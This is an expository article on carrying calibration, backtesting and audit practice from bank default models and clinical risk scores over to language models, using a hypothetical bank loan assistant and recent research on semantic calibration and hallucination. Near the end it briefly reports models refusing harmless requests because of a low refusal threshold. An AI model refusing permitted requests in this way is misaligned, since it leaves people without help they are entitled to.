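# Applying calibration, audit and backtesting to language models that write free-form text

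## How scoring models in credit and medicine are validated

Validating a model means gathering evidence that it is fit for a stated use, and the people who do this are independent of its builders. Banks validate models that estimate which borrowers will fail to repay, while hospitals and medical researchers validate models that estimate which patients have a disease or will develop one. Much of this work is checking calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 20% of the cases that a model gives a 20% probability should turn out positive. Validators also backtest models by running them on past cases as if they were new and comparing the output with what happened. An audit is an independent examination of a model, its records or its effects against stated criteria.

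Statisticians and supervisors developed these methods for models that return a number. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, returns text. The text is often free-form, meaning that it isn't restricted to a fixed list of answers and many different texts may be acceptable. Banks and hospitals have begun to use language models too. How far the methods apply to them depends on what each method requires, and those requirements are easiest to see in scoring models.

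### What the models put out, and what validators look at

A default model assigns each borrower a probability of default, usually over one year. Banks sort borrowers with similar probabilities into rating grades, attach one probability to each grade, and use it to work out how much capital they must hold against the loans. Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data*, point out that banks report this probability as a long-run average, not a forecast for the coming year, so one bad year does not by itself prove it wrong.

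A clinical risk model does the same for patients. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, use the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Clinicians often choose the more extensive operation if this probability is at least 10%. Using that threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one that a malignant tumour justifies, which is a judgement about harm. It also means that the predicted probabilities need to be accurate, in addition to ranking patients correctly. A woman whose true risk is 15% but whose predicted risk is 8% gets the wrong operation, even if the model has ranked her correctly relative to other patients.

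The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US banking regulators, divides validation at banks into three parts. To assess conceptual soundness, validators examine the model's design, including its assumptions, the choice of data and the developers' tests. Where there is little theory to rely on, they may compare the model with other models. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with real-world outcomes, including through backtests. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs well when products, clients and markets change. The regulators want "effective challenge" throughout validation, meaning criticism from experts with the competence, independence and standing in the bank to get a model changed. They define a model as something that produces "quantitative estimates", and a footnote excludes generative AI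 from the guidance.

A validator can judge much of the design from documents. Outcomes analysis needs measurements.

### Measuring calibration

Here pᵢ is the model's predicted probability of an event, such as a default or a malignant tumour, in case i. The outcome yᵢ is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of cases.

The simplest check divides the observed number of events by the expected number, which is the sum of the probabilities:

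O:E = Σ yᵢ / Σ pᵢ

A ratio of observed to predicted cases above 1 means that the model underestimates risk. When researchers tested ADNEX on 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumour, but the model's probabilities added up to about 353, giving a ratio of 1.23.

The calibration intercept and slope come from a logistic regression of the outcomes on the model's own predictions. Both use log-odds, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). For the intercept, the validator fits

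logit P(yᵢ = 1) = α + logit(pᵢ)

and reads off α. Zero is perfect, and a positive value again means underestimation. ADNEX had an intercept of 0.81, so on average the odds of malignancy were a little over twice what the model had stated. For the slope, the validator lets the coefficient vary as well:

logit P(yᵢ = 1) = α + β · logit(pᵢ)

Here β should be 1. A lower value means that the predictions are too extreme, too high for patients at high risk and too low for those at low risk. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, with a confidence interval that includes 1, so its predictions had about the right spread, although their overall level was wrong. A model can also get both the level and the spread wrong. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a model for blocked coronary arteries that was developed at 18 European and American centres and then tested in Innsbruck. Its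 intercept was −1.04 and its slope 0.63, so the predicted risks were too high on average and too spread out.

A reliability diagram, or calibration plot, shows where a model overestimates and where it underestimates, which two numbers cannot fully describe. The validator sorts the cases by predicted probability, divides them into five or ten groups of equal size, and plots the observed share of events in each group against the average prediction. If the model is calibrated, the points lie along the diagonal. For ADNEX, nearly the whole curve lay above the diagonal. The 2019 article mentions a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without for such a plot.

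Expected calibration error compresses the diagram into one figure. With nₖ cases in group k, an average prediction of p̄ₖ and an observed share of ȳₖ,

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · |p̄ₖ − ȳₖ|

Expected calibration error is popular in machine learning because it is a single number. But its value depends on how the predictions are grouped, and it doesn't show whether they are too high or too low. Van Calster and colleagues consider it optional and the calibration plot essential.

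The Brier score skips the grouping and averages the squared error over individual cases:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A perfect Brier score is zero. Reporting anything other than the true probabilities makes the expected score worse. But the score mixes calibration with the ability to tell cases apart, and its scale depends on how common the event is. A model that assigns everyone the average rate scores 0.25 when half the cases are events and about 0.02 when 2% are.

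Van Calster and colleagues also corrected ADNEX by refitting the intercept and slope on the 894 women, then recalculated all the figures. The last row is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen woman with a malignant tumour has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen woman with a benign one.

| Measure | Perfect value | ADNEX as published | After recalibration |
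|---|---|---|---|
| Observed/expected ratio | 1 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.091 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0 | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.911 | 0.911 |

The perfect values in the right-hand column are expected, since the correction and the test used the same women. The unchanged AUROC is more interesting.

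### Good ranking, wrong probabilities

Recalibration could not have changed the AUROC, because ranking measures use only the order of the predictions and recalibration leaves that order alone. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would also leave the AUROC at 0.911, but even a woman who almost certainly had cancer would then fall below the threshold for the extensive operation.

In practice the errors are smaller but still do harm. The 2019 article by Van Calster and colleagues cites a comparison of two models that predict ten-year heart risk, tested on two million patients in the United Kingdom. QRISK2 had an AUROC of 0.771 and was well calibrated. NICE Framingham ranked patients slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.776, but overestimated their risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would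 select 206. Anyone who chose by AUROC alone would pick NICE Framingham and treat nearly twice as many men.

Outside medicine, researchers often report only how well a model ranks cases. In *The C-index illusion*, da Silva and Alvares (2026) rebuilt three published studies that used survival models, which predict the time until an event. The events were hard-drive failure, default on peer-to-peer loans, and users' departure from online forums. All three original papers had reported the C-index, the equivalent of the AUROC for such models, but not calibration. The rebuilt hard-drive model had a C-index of 0.96, close to perfect. It predicted that 3.1% of drives would fail within twelve months, and 4.3% did. After three years the gap had grown to about two percentage points. Da Silva and Alvares measured these results on the same drives they used to fit the model, which normally makes a model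 look better than it is. They planned a check on held-out drives, but the model did not converge on the smaller training set.

The loan data showed a sharper contrast but are weaker evidence than the hard-drive result. Of two models, the one with the better C-index (0.656 against 0.650) had the worse time-averaged Brier score (0.547 against 0.481). With only two models, chance could easily produce such a reversal, and the pre-registered test was not significant. The hard-drive result and the heart-risk comparison are together enough to show that, in practice, a good ranking score does not replace a calibration check.

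Miscalibration has several common causes. A model that is too complex for its data learns noise and becomes overconfident. A model fitted where a disease is common will overestimate risk where it is rare. Populations and treatments also change. For example, clinics in Europe now transfer fewer embryos in fertility treatment than they did, which can make a model fitted to the older practice inaccurate. Sometimes the only problem in a new setting is that predictions are too high or too low overall. *Validation of the UB‐ROSC Score for Predicting OHCA Survival in Chiayi City* evaluates a score for the chance that circulation returns after a cardiac arrest outside hospital. In that Taiwanese city, the score had an acceptable slope of 0.90 and an intercept of +0.71. It still separated patients with better chances from those with worse ones, but more patients regained circulation than it predicted.

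### A worked test: 31 defaults where the model predicted 20

Suppose a bank has 1,000 borrowers in one rating grade, and its model gives each a 2% chance of default, so the expected number of defaults is 20. At the end of the year, the bank counts 31 defaults.

The observed/expected ratio is 1.55, the calibration intercept is 0.45, and the expected calibration error is 0.011, or 1.1 percentage points. The Brier score is 0.0302, and it would have been 0.0300 if the model had predicted the observed rate of 3.1% for everyone. A validator who watched only the Brier score would hardly notice that defaults were one and a half times the predicted number.

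None of this tells the bank whether the excess is bad luck. For that it can use the binomial test. If each borrower defaults with probability PD, independently of the rest, the number of defaults among n borrowers follows a binomial distribution, and the observed default rate should stay below

limit = PD + z · √(PD · (1 − PD) / n)

with z = 1.645 for a 95% confidence level. Here the limit is 0.02 + 1.645 × 0.0044, or 2.73%, which is about 27 defaults. The grade fails with 31. The exact probability of 31 or more defaults under a true rate of 2% is about 1.3%.

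A pass would have been weaker evidence for the grade's predicted default rate than it seems. If the true rate were 3%, the bank would still see 27 or fewer defaults about a third of the time, and the grade would pass.

The test assumes that borrowers default independently, but they share an economy, and in a recession they default together. Casellina and colleagues calculate that for 200 borrowers with a 5% default probability, the limit is 15 defaults under independence. It rises to 20 with a 5% correlation between borrowers' creditworthiness, and to 27 if bad years also tend strongly to follow bad years. For the grade of 1,000 borrowers, their approximation gives a limit of about 42 with the same 5% correlation and no link between years. The 31 defaults that failed the test under independence now pass comfortably, only because the validator has changed an assumption.

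Casellina and colleagues tested loans to small and medium-sized companies at 45 EU banks between 2017 and 2024. When they assumed that defaults were independent, the rating grades that failed the test held 16.7% of the loan exposure. When they assumed more realistic correlations between defaults, the share fell to about 3%.

Sample size also matters, because a large sample can make a grade fail over a very small deviation. In one of their examples, the predicted rate is 0.83% and the observed rate is 0.92%. The grade passes easily with 500 borrowers but fails with 50,000, though the difference is only 0.09 percentage points. A validator therefore has to consider the size of the deviation as well as the test result. Casellina and colleagues do this by calculating how much capital the banks would need if they corrected every failing grade. Even on the stricter test, the banks' combined core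 capital ratio would drop by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

### The Basel traffic-light backtest

The best-known backtest in banking checks a bank's model of its trading losses. The Basel Committee, the international body of banking supervisors, introduced it in January 1996 in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"*. Each day the model produces a value-at-risk, a loss threshold that the trading loss should exceed on only 1% of days. Days when the loss exceeds it are called exceptions, and an accurate model should produce two or three over 250 trading days, roughly a year.

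Under the current rules, in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the number of exceptions puts the model in one of three zones, and the zone affects how much capital the bank must hold. The Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* contains the binomial probabilities behind the boundaries, from which one can work out how often a model of a given quality lands in each zone:

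| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Capital multiplier | Accurate model (limit holds on 99% of days) | Limit holds on 98% of days | Limit holds on 97% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 | 89% | 44% | 13% |
| Amber | 5–9 | 1.70–1.92 | 11% | 53% | 65% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | under 0.1% | 3% | 22% |

A model whose limit holds on 98% of days has exceptions twice as often as it should, yet it still gets a green result 44% of the time. Any single cut-off would either reject too many accurate models or pass too many bad ones. The Basel Committee therefore kept an amber zone, in which the bank faces a surcharge and the supervisor should seek more information before reaching a conclusion. A red result is close to proof that the model is faulty, and the supervisor may forbid its use. A year of unambiguous yes-or-no daily outcomes is about as good as backtesting data get, but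 it still leaves considerable doubt about whether a model is accurate. These probabilities also assume that the days are independent.

Much of the rulebook deals with what counts as the outcome. The model assesses only the positions held the evening before, but traders buy and sell during the day and earn fees. So the bank must compute both the actual profit or loss and a hypothetical one that assumes the positions did not change. It counts exceptions for each and uses the higher count. A day with a missing figure also counts as an exception, so the bank has no incentive to lose data. The bank must explain every exception in writing.

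### Two meanings of audit

In the older of its two senses, an audit means that someone independent goes through the records and repeats the work to see whether the result is the same. The study by da Silva and Alvares shows what this can reveal. Their first attempt at the hard-drive model gave a C-index of 0.981, higher than the published 0.958, because the original study had kept only healthy drives more than seven years old, together with failed drives of any age. Without that filter, a single variable, the hours a drive had been switched on, accounted for 0.28 of the C-index, so the model had mostly learned that old drives fail. One of the two loan models never quite matched its published figure (0.650 against 0.674) because the original paper left out some of the settings an auditor would need to repeat the work exactly.

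Under the Federal Reserve guidance, a bank's internal auditors assess whether its validation practices are rigorous and whether staff follow the policies. They generally do not redo the validation.

In the newer sense, an audit is a test for unequal treatment. A common yardstick is the four-fifths ratio, which US employment regulators adopted in 1978 as a rule of thumb for hiring and which analysts of lending have borrowed:

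ratio = approval rate of the group in question / approval rate of the group with the highest rate

If one group's approval rate divided by another's is below 0.8, that is a warning sign. If a bank approves 60% of the applicants in one group and 45% in another, the ratio is 0.75 and someone should investigate. The rule is crude. With ten applicants in each group, a single approval can move the ratio across 0.8. The result also depends on whether one counts approvals or refusals. Approval rates of 98% and 96% give a ratio of 0.98, although the second group is refused twice as often. The rule also doesn't account for whether the groups repay equally well.

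Van Calster and colleagues suggest separate calibration plots for subgroups as a fairness check, and draw them for ADNEX in premenopausal and postmenopausal patients. This check can disagree with a comparison of approval rates, since a lender may approve two groups at similar rates using probabilities that are right for one group and wrong for the other.

### Five conditions, and an assistant that does not meet them

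The same bank might also put a language model on its website to answer customers' questions about loans, such as whether early repayment carries a fee, which documents a self-employed applicant needs, or what happens after a missed instalment. A wrong answer can cost a customer money, so the bank has good reason to validate the assistant as carefully as the model it uses to predict defaults. But the statistical tools above work only if five conditions hold.

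1. The model must make a numerical prediction, because every calibration formula starts from pᵢ. The loan assistant returns a paragraph with no probability attached.

2. There must be a defined event. Even default takes some care: in the loan data that da Silva and Alvares used, the estimated share of defaults within a year was 22.2% or 20.0%, depending on how the analyst treated loans that borrowers had repaid early. For the assistant, many differently worded answers are acceptable, so somebody must first decide what counts as a correct one, for instance by grouping texts with the same meaning.

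3. Someone must observe the outcome. A year later the bank knows who defaulted, and after the operation the hospital knows whether the tumour was malignant. The assistant's customer reads the answer and leaves, and the bank seldom learns whether it was right.

4. There must be many comparable cases, such as the 1,000 borrowers in one grade or the 250 trading days. The assistant's customers differ in what they ask, how they put it and what their contracts contain, so the bank has no ready-made group of a thousand similar answers to count.

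5. The model must stay the same between the test and its use, or last year's outcomes are evidence about something the bank no longer runs. The assistant can change whenever the supplier updates the language model or the bank rewrites its instructions, and it may answer the same question differently on two occasions even when nobody has touched it.

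## What theory says about calibrating a model that writes text

The loan assistant's answers come without a probability, but the language model computes many probabilities to write each one. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The token probabilities are the obvious candidates for the missing pᵢ.

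### Token probabilities are not answer probabilities

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it falls with length whatever the content. Twenty tokens at 90% each give 0.9²⁰, or 12%. Wording matters as well. Suppose a customer asks what it costs to repay a certain loan early, and the right answer is 1% of the balance. With invented numbers, the model's probabilities might look like this:

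| Text | Probability | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "There is no fee." | 0.20 | No fee |
| "It costs 1%." | 0.18 | 1% |
| "The fee is 1% of the balance." | 0.15 | 1% |
| "You pay one percent." | 0.12 | 1% |
| "1% of what you still owe." | 0.10 | 1% |
| All other wordings of 1% | 0.15 | 1% |
| All wordings of 2% | 0.10 | 2% |

The most probable single text is wrong, but texts that give the right fee have 70% of the probability in total. Each number in the table is the probability that the model will write certain strings, not the probability that the assistant is right. To find the probability that the model gives a particular answer, one has to add up the rows that mean the same thing.

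Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem, because one token (A, B, C or D) is the whole answer. In free text, good calibration over tokens can mean very little. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it. Their token probabilities are naturally calibrated, but they mostly produce gibberish.

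### Grouping texts by meaning

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, turn the adding-up into a definition. Let x be a question, z a text that the model might write, and y a reference answer. A collapsing function B sorts each text into one of a finite number of classes, ideally one class per meaning. The model's probabilities over texts then induce a distribution over classes:

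πₓ(k) = Σ P(z | x), summed over all texts z with B(x, z) = k

The semantic confidence is the probability of the most likely class, k*:

c(x) = πₓ(k*)

The semantic accuracy a(x) is 1 if the reference answer also falls into k*, and 0 otherwise. The model is B-confidence-calibrated if, at every level of confidence q that occurs,

E[a(x) | c(x) = q] = q

So among questions with 70% semantic confidence, the most likely class should be right 70% of the time.

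Nobody can sum over all possible texts, so in practice we sample. Suppose the bank asks the model the early-repayment question ten times. Seven answers state a fee of 1% in various wordings, two state that there is no fee, and one states a fee of 2%. The estimated semantic confidence is 0.7. The bank's tariff lists 1%, so the accuracy is 1.

To check calibration, the bank has to pool many questions with similar confidence, as it pools borrowers in a rating grade. If 200 questions have confidence near 0.7 and the most common class is right on only 110 of them, the model is overconfident by 15 percentage points. The tools for scoring models then work as before, with c(x) as the prediction and a(x) as the outcome.

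Ten samples give only a rough estimate. If the true share is 0.7, the standard error is about 14 percentage points with ten answers and still about 6 with fifty. Accuracy is also measured on the most common class, while a customer receives a single answer. On this question the model has an accuracy of 1, but it would tell three customers in ten the wrong fee. A bank that wants the figure to describe its service must either send out the most common answer or score individual answers.

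### Calibration as the absence of an easy improvement

A base model is trained only to predict text, so it is not obvious why it would be calibrated about meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation based on the training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next.

Imagine that on questions where the model has 70% semantic confidence, it is right only 60% of the time. There is then a simple way to lower its loss. On all those questions, shrink the probability of every text in the top class by the same factor and scale up the rest, until the class holds 60%. The wordings inside the class keep their relative shares, so only the part of the loss that depends on the class changes:

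before: −0.6 · ln 0.7 − 0.4 · ln 0.3 = 0.696

after: −0.6 · ln 0.6 − 0.4 · ln 0.4 = 0.673

More generally, we can multiply the top class's probability by a factor e^τ and rescale. At τ = 0, the slope of the average loss is the average confidence minus the accuracy. Lowering the class's probability therefore reduces the loss when confidence exceeds accuracy, and raising it reduces the loss when confidence is below accuracy. If the two are equal, neither change helps. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, for every collapsing function B, a model is perfectly B-confidence-calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind, with a factor that may vary with the confidence level, would lower its expected loss. They also prove an approximate version, in which nearly calibrated models are those whose expected loss such adjustments could lower only slightly.

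This theorem does not show that any real model is calibrated. That also requires training to have already made the adjustment, and the argument that it has is partly conjecture. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that a base model has already made every improvement that would be easy for it to learn. The assumption is fairly modest, since it does not require the model to be the best possible in any overall sense, and a theorem from earlier work supports a weaker version of it.

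This particular adjustment also has to be easy. The model writes one token at a time. To make "1%" answers rarer, it must change the probabilities from the first token on, so before writing anything it must estimate how likely it is to end up in the "1%" class. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if such estimates are available at each point in the text, a small circuit on top of the model can make the adjustment. A slightly larger model could therefore represent the adjustment, but the proof doesn't show that training would find it.

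The argument predicts that a base model will be calibrated where it can predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be spread over the classes, even if it cannot identify the right class. The prediction does not apply when the model reaches its answer only through written-out reasoning. Nor does it apply after developers train the model further for rewards, because training then no longer minimises the loss in the argument. It also covers only questions that resemble the training text, and Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised if it failed on a test built from popular misconceptions.

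### Tests on base and post-trained models

To check this, they ran more than 650 evaluations on open models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematical questions (GSM8K, which has school word problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2, which has mostly competition problems) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA). They took up to 10,000 questions from each set and sampled 50 answers to each question. The prompts asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence or, in mathematics only, written-out reasoning. Simple text rules extracted the mathematical results where possible, and another language model grouped the remaining answers by meaning.

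| Model | Style of answer | Did the theory predict calibration? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Phrase or sentence | Yes | Nearly all well calibrated |
| Base | Written-out reasoning | No | Underconfident |
| Post-trained | Phrase or sentence | No | Many overconfident |
| Post-trained | Written-out reasoning | No | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Base models with a billion parameters or fewer were about as well calibrated as large ones, and more accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. A comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B suggests that the type of post-training causes the differences in calibration. The base version and a version trained further on example answers, still with the prediction loss, were fairly well calibrated. A version also trained on preferences between answers, which uses a different objective,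 was clearly worse.

The underconfidence with reasoning comes from how confidence is defined. On the school problems, the most common final answer was nearly always right, but many of the 50 attempts reached a different one, so accuracy was close to 100% and confidence was well below it.

In the most direct test of the mechanism, Nakkiran and colleagues used five base models from the Qwen2.5 family. For each style of answer, they trained a small add-on to predict the model's spread of final answers from the question alone. Where the add-on predicted well, the model was well calibrated. The add-on predicted badly on the reasoning prompts and on the smallest model's full sentences, and calibration errors were also large in those cases. The results are only 15 data points from one model family and one set of problems, but they match the theory's predictions.

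The favourable result concerns base models, which is a problem for the bank because an assistant that follows instructions is a post-trained model. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging findings in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*. They collected 685,000 responses to scientific and mathematical questions from up to 20 models. Many of the instruction-tuned models put nearly all the token probability on a single answer option. But agreement between repeated long answers was still well calibrated, even in post-trained models that reasoned at length.

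The two studies measure slightly different things. On multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues had the models assess one option at a time, so each response fell into one of two classes, "correct" or "incorrect". One of their main summary measures is the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which can be perfect even for a model that overstates every confidence by ten points. The theory gives no reason to expect post-trained models to be calibrated, but it doesn't rule it out, so a bank would have to measure the calibration of its own model.

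### Who draws the classes

All of these results depend on B, and the definition accepts any B. In the example of the ten answers about the repayment fee, eight answers agree if the classes are "fee" and "no fee", so the confidence is 0.8. If the classes also separate fees by size, the confidence is 0.7, because seven answers give "1%". If four of those seven add that the fee lapses in the last year of the loan, and B treats that as a different meaning, the confidence is 0.4. If B puts every answer in a single class, the confidence is always 1 and the answer always counts as "right", so the model is perfectly calibrated but its confidence is useless.

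A model can be calibrated for one choice of classes and not for another, and mathematics cannot settle which one a bank should care about. It seems sensible to draw the line where a customer would act differently, and to draw it before looking at any results, since someone who may choose B afterwards can choose a flattering one. This is a judgement about harm, like the 10% threshold for ovarian surgery. (Whoever or whatever then sorts the answers will also make mistakes, which is a separate problem.)

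Calibration is harder when a question has several correct answers. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, compare two questions. When asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol, a model is right in 18 of 20 samples, and its confidence is 0.9. When asked to name a headache drug sold without a prescription, it is again right in 18 of 20 samples, but the answer is paracetamol in 6 and ibuprofen in 12. Its confidence in paracetamol is therefore only 0.3. Semantic confidence, which is based on the most common class of answers, would be 0.6, still far below the 90% of answers that are correct.

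The model's 0.6 would be calibrated under the definition if writers of reference answers also named ibuprofen 60% of the time. The model would have correctly predicted what a reference text contains, but a customer can't use that prediction to judge whether the advice is sound.

The effect is large in practice. Wang and colleagues built 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six correct answers each. As the number of correct answers rose from one to six, the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 48.0% to 61.7%, while its confidence, measured by agreement between samples, fell from 51.3% to 35.9%. The confidence of an 8-billion-parameter version fell by only 5.6 points, presumably because it knew fewer of the alternative answers, so adding them caused less disagreement between its samples.

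Wang and colleagues propose adding up the probabilities of the sampled answers instead of relying on one. But the sum also grows when the model splits most of its probability between two wrong answers, and they judge the confidence scores by AUROC, which measures ranking rather than calibration. They also had to pick subjects in which somebody could list every correct answer. But a customer who asks how to lower a monthly loan payment could lengthen the loan, refinance it or repay part of it early, and whether each is good advice depends on the customer.

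### Answers that are partly right

A longer reply may give the correct fee but leave out the notice period. Neither "right" nor "wrong" describes such a reply well, and "80% confident" could mean either an 80% chance that it is entirely correct or certainty that it is 80% correct. In *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) therefore replace the single confidence figure with a distribution over scores.

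Suppose reviewers mark replies from 0 to 5. The model has a confidence h(A, s) for each score s that its reply A might receive, and these confidences sum to 1. For the reply without the notice period, it might put 60% on a 4, 30% on a 5 and 10% on a 3. It is calibrated if, among all replies for which it puts 60% on a 4, reviewers give a 4 to 60%, and likewise for every other score and percentage. With Y as the score actually given, the error at one score is

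ECE(s) = E | P(Y = s | h(A, s)) − h(A, s) |

and the total weights each score by how often it occurs:

ECE-M = Σₛ P(Y = s) · ECE(s)

Reviewers who disagree fit in easily, because the correct score can be a distribution too.

The formula ignores the order of the scores. A model that put all its probability on a 5 is penalised equally whether the reply earns a 4 or a 0, so Huang and colleagues also report the correlation between expected and actual scores. Deciding how to obtain the model's distribution is harder, and they tried two methods. In one, the model marked its own reply several times. The other compared the reply with other samples and assumed that a reply 80% similar to them was 80% correct. That assumption worked better on some tasks than on others. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, comparing samples gave an error of 18.3%, against 29.0% for self-marking. On news summaries,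 comparing samples gave an error of 64.5%, against 15.2% for self-marking. Two good summaries of one article can differ a great deal, so disagreement between them is weak evidence of the quality of either.

### Calibrated models and invented facts

Under certain assumptions, a calibrated language model must hallucinate, meaning state plausible falsehoods, at a predictable rate. This is the best-known theorem on the subject, and it seems to make calibration less desirable than it has looked so far.

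Kalai and Vempala consider arbitrary facts, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can derive from other facts. They assume that the model writes without a prompt and that its training data has no errors and at most one such fact per document. There are far more plausible falsehoods than facts, and nothing in the data distinguishes an unseen fact from an unseen falsehood.

Real text keeps including facts that were not in the training data, so a model that matches the statistics of real text must give some probability to statements it has never seen. Since it cannot tell which of these are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, nearly all of that probability goes to false statements.

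How much probability is at stake can be estimated with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The chance that the next fact is new is roughly the share of observations in the sample that occurred exactly once. Calling this share MF, and with n training documents, Kalai and Vempala prove that with a probability of at least 99%

hallucination rate ≥ MF − miscalibration − 300 · (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

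If half of all posts about lunches describe a lunch mentioned nowhere else, a calibrated model can be expected to invent about half of the lunches it describes. The theorem gives no reason to expect errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or errors about books and articles, which many texts mention. Invented references must therefore have another cause.

The follow-up, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, adds prompts and the option of answering "I don't know". It starts from the task of telling valid texts from random plausible errors. Any language model can do this after a fashion if one counts a text as valid when its probability exceeds a threshold. Leaving aside a small term for the number of valid texts, the result is

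error rate of generated text ≥ 2 · (error rate in telling valid from invalid) − δ

Here δ is the difference between the share of the model's own texts above the threshold and the share of training texts above it. An auditor with access to the probabilities and the training data could estimate it easily. δ also equals the slope of the loss under a simple rescaling of probabilities, so ordinary training should keep it small. Nakkiran and colleagues use the same argument for meanings.

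Kalai and colleagues illustrate the bound with birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, one would expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Their exact theorem subtracts correction terms, so with δ = 0 the guaranteed minimum is 18% for 100 million training examples and under 8% for one million. The 2023 formula gives no guarantee here, because with 364 wrong dates for each right one, it subtracts 0.82 for possible falsehoods alone.

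"Calibrated" means something different in these theorems than it does for the loan assistant's confidence. Kalai and Vempala compare how often a model produces a piece of information with how often that information occurs in real text. Calibration of semantic confidence compares the model's confidence in its answer to a question with how often such answers are right. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and spreads its answers evenly over 365 dates. Its semantic confidence is about 0.3%, and it will be right about 0.3% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated even though almost every date it states is wrong. The harm comes from stating a date without the 0.3%. Anyone who asked the model the same question a few times would see its answers vary.

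The theorem does not argue against calibrated confidence or make falsehoods inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate, though it would imitate real text poorly and be badly calibrated in their sense. They attribute the persistence of confident guessing after post-training mostly to tests that give one point for a right answer and none for either an error or an admission of ignorance, which makes guessing always the better strategy. They propose stating a threshold t in the prompt and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds 90%. A tester can then check whether the model answers and abstains when it should at different thresholds, without extracting a probability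 from it or grouping its differently worded answers by meaning.

Giving up calibration is not enough to avoid hallucination, however. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that within Kalai and Vempala's framework, hallucination depends on whether the model makes statements that are absent from its training data. A model that does so hallucinates with high probability, calibrated or not, and more training data alone does not prevent it. But the framework counts any sentence that could never occur in the source of the training text as a hallucination, even if it is true. It also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which excludes any statement whose truth a model could work out.

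It is hard to say how well the bound describes real models. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) found that the numerical relation between once-seen facts, miscalibration and hallucination varied considerably with the type and size of model and with the data, so they treat the relation as qualitative. They also note that miscalibration in this sense depends on the true distribution of facts, which often can't be observed outside experiments.

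The loan assistant is in a better position than these theorems suggest, because the bank can put the current tariff into the prompt. The theorems concern what a model writes from memory, and a fee on a discontinued loan may well have appeared only once in the model's training data. With the tariff in the prompt, an invented fee contradicts the document. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why such errors must occur, because a check against the document could filter them out.

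### Is every failure a failure of calibration?

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, stretch the concept much further. In a position paper from November 2026, they argue that many failures which researchers study separately are all forms of miscalibration, and they distinguish four:

| Form | What should match | Example |
|---|---|---|
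| Probabilistic | Sampled outputs and a distribution stated in the prompt | A model asked for a random number from 1 to 10 picks 7 over 60% of the time |
| Semantic | Confidence and correctness | A model confidently counts two Rs in "strawberry" |
| Distributional | The spread of outputs and the range of valid ones | Stories about Black characters all use the same few slang words |
| Metacognitive | The model's estimate of its competence and its actual success | A model spends a thousand tokens on 2 + 3 |

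The random-number example fits the claim well because the prompt states the target and anyone can count the outputs. The "strawberry" example fits only partly, since a model that answered two Rs with 30% confidence could be perfectly calibrated and still wrong. Kalai and colleagues attribute such miscounts to models that are poor at the task, partly because they process tokens rather than letters. A model that spelled out a similar word letter by letter got the count right. Hu and colleagues accept that a calibrated model can make mistakes, which means that calibration explains the model's misplaced confidence but not its miscount.

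They also list refusals of harmless requests, which have a similar gap. A model could estimate the risk of harm accurately and still refuse too often because its developers set the threshold for refusing too low. Hu and colleagues see this gap in a medical example, where a model gives a diagnosis despite low confidence because its training favours responsiveness.

Their main reply to the objection that these are separate problems is that separate remedies are patches. Looking up documents, for instance, reduces hallucination but leaves the model's confidence as unreliable as before. They describe the framework as "diagnostic rather than causal", yet in the same reply they call for research that targets the common "root". The evidence they cite supports only the diagnostic claim. It documents many mismatches between what models do and what they should do, but doesn't show that one deficit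 produces them all.

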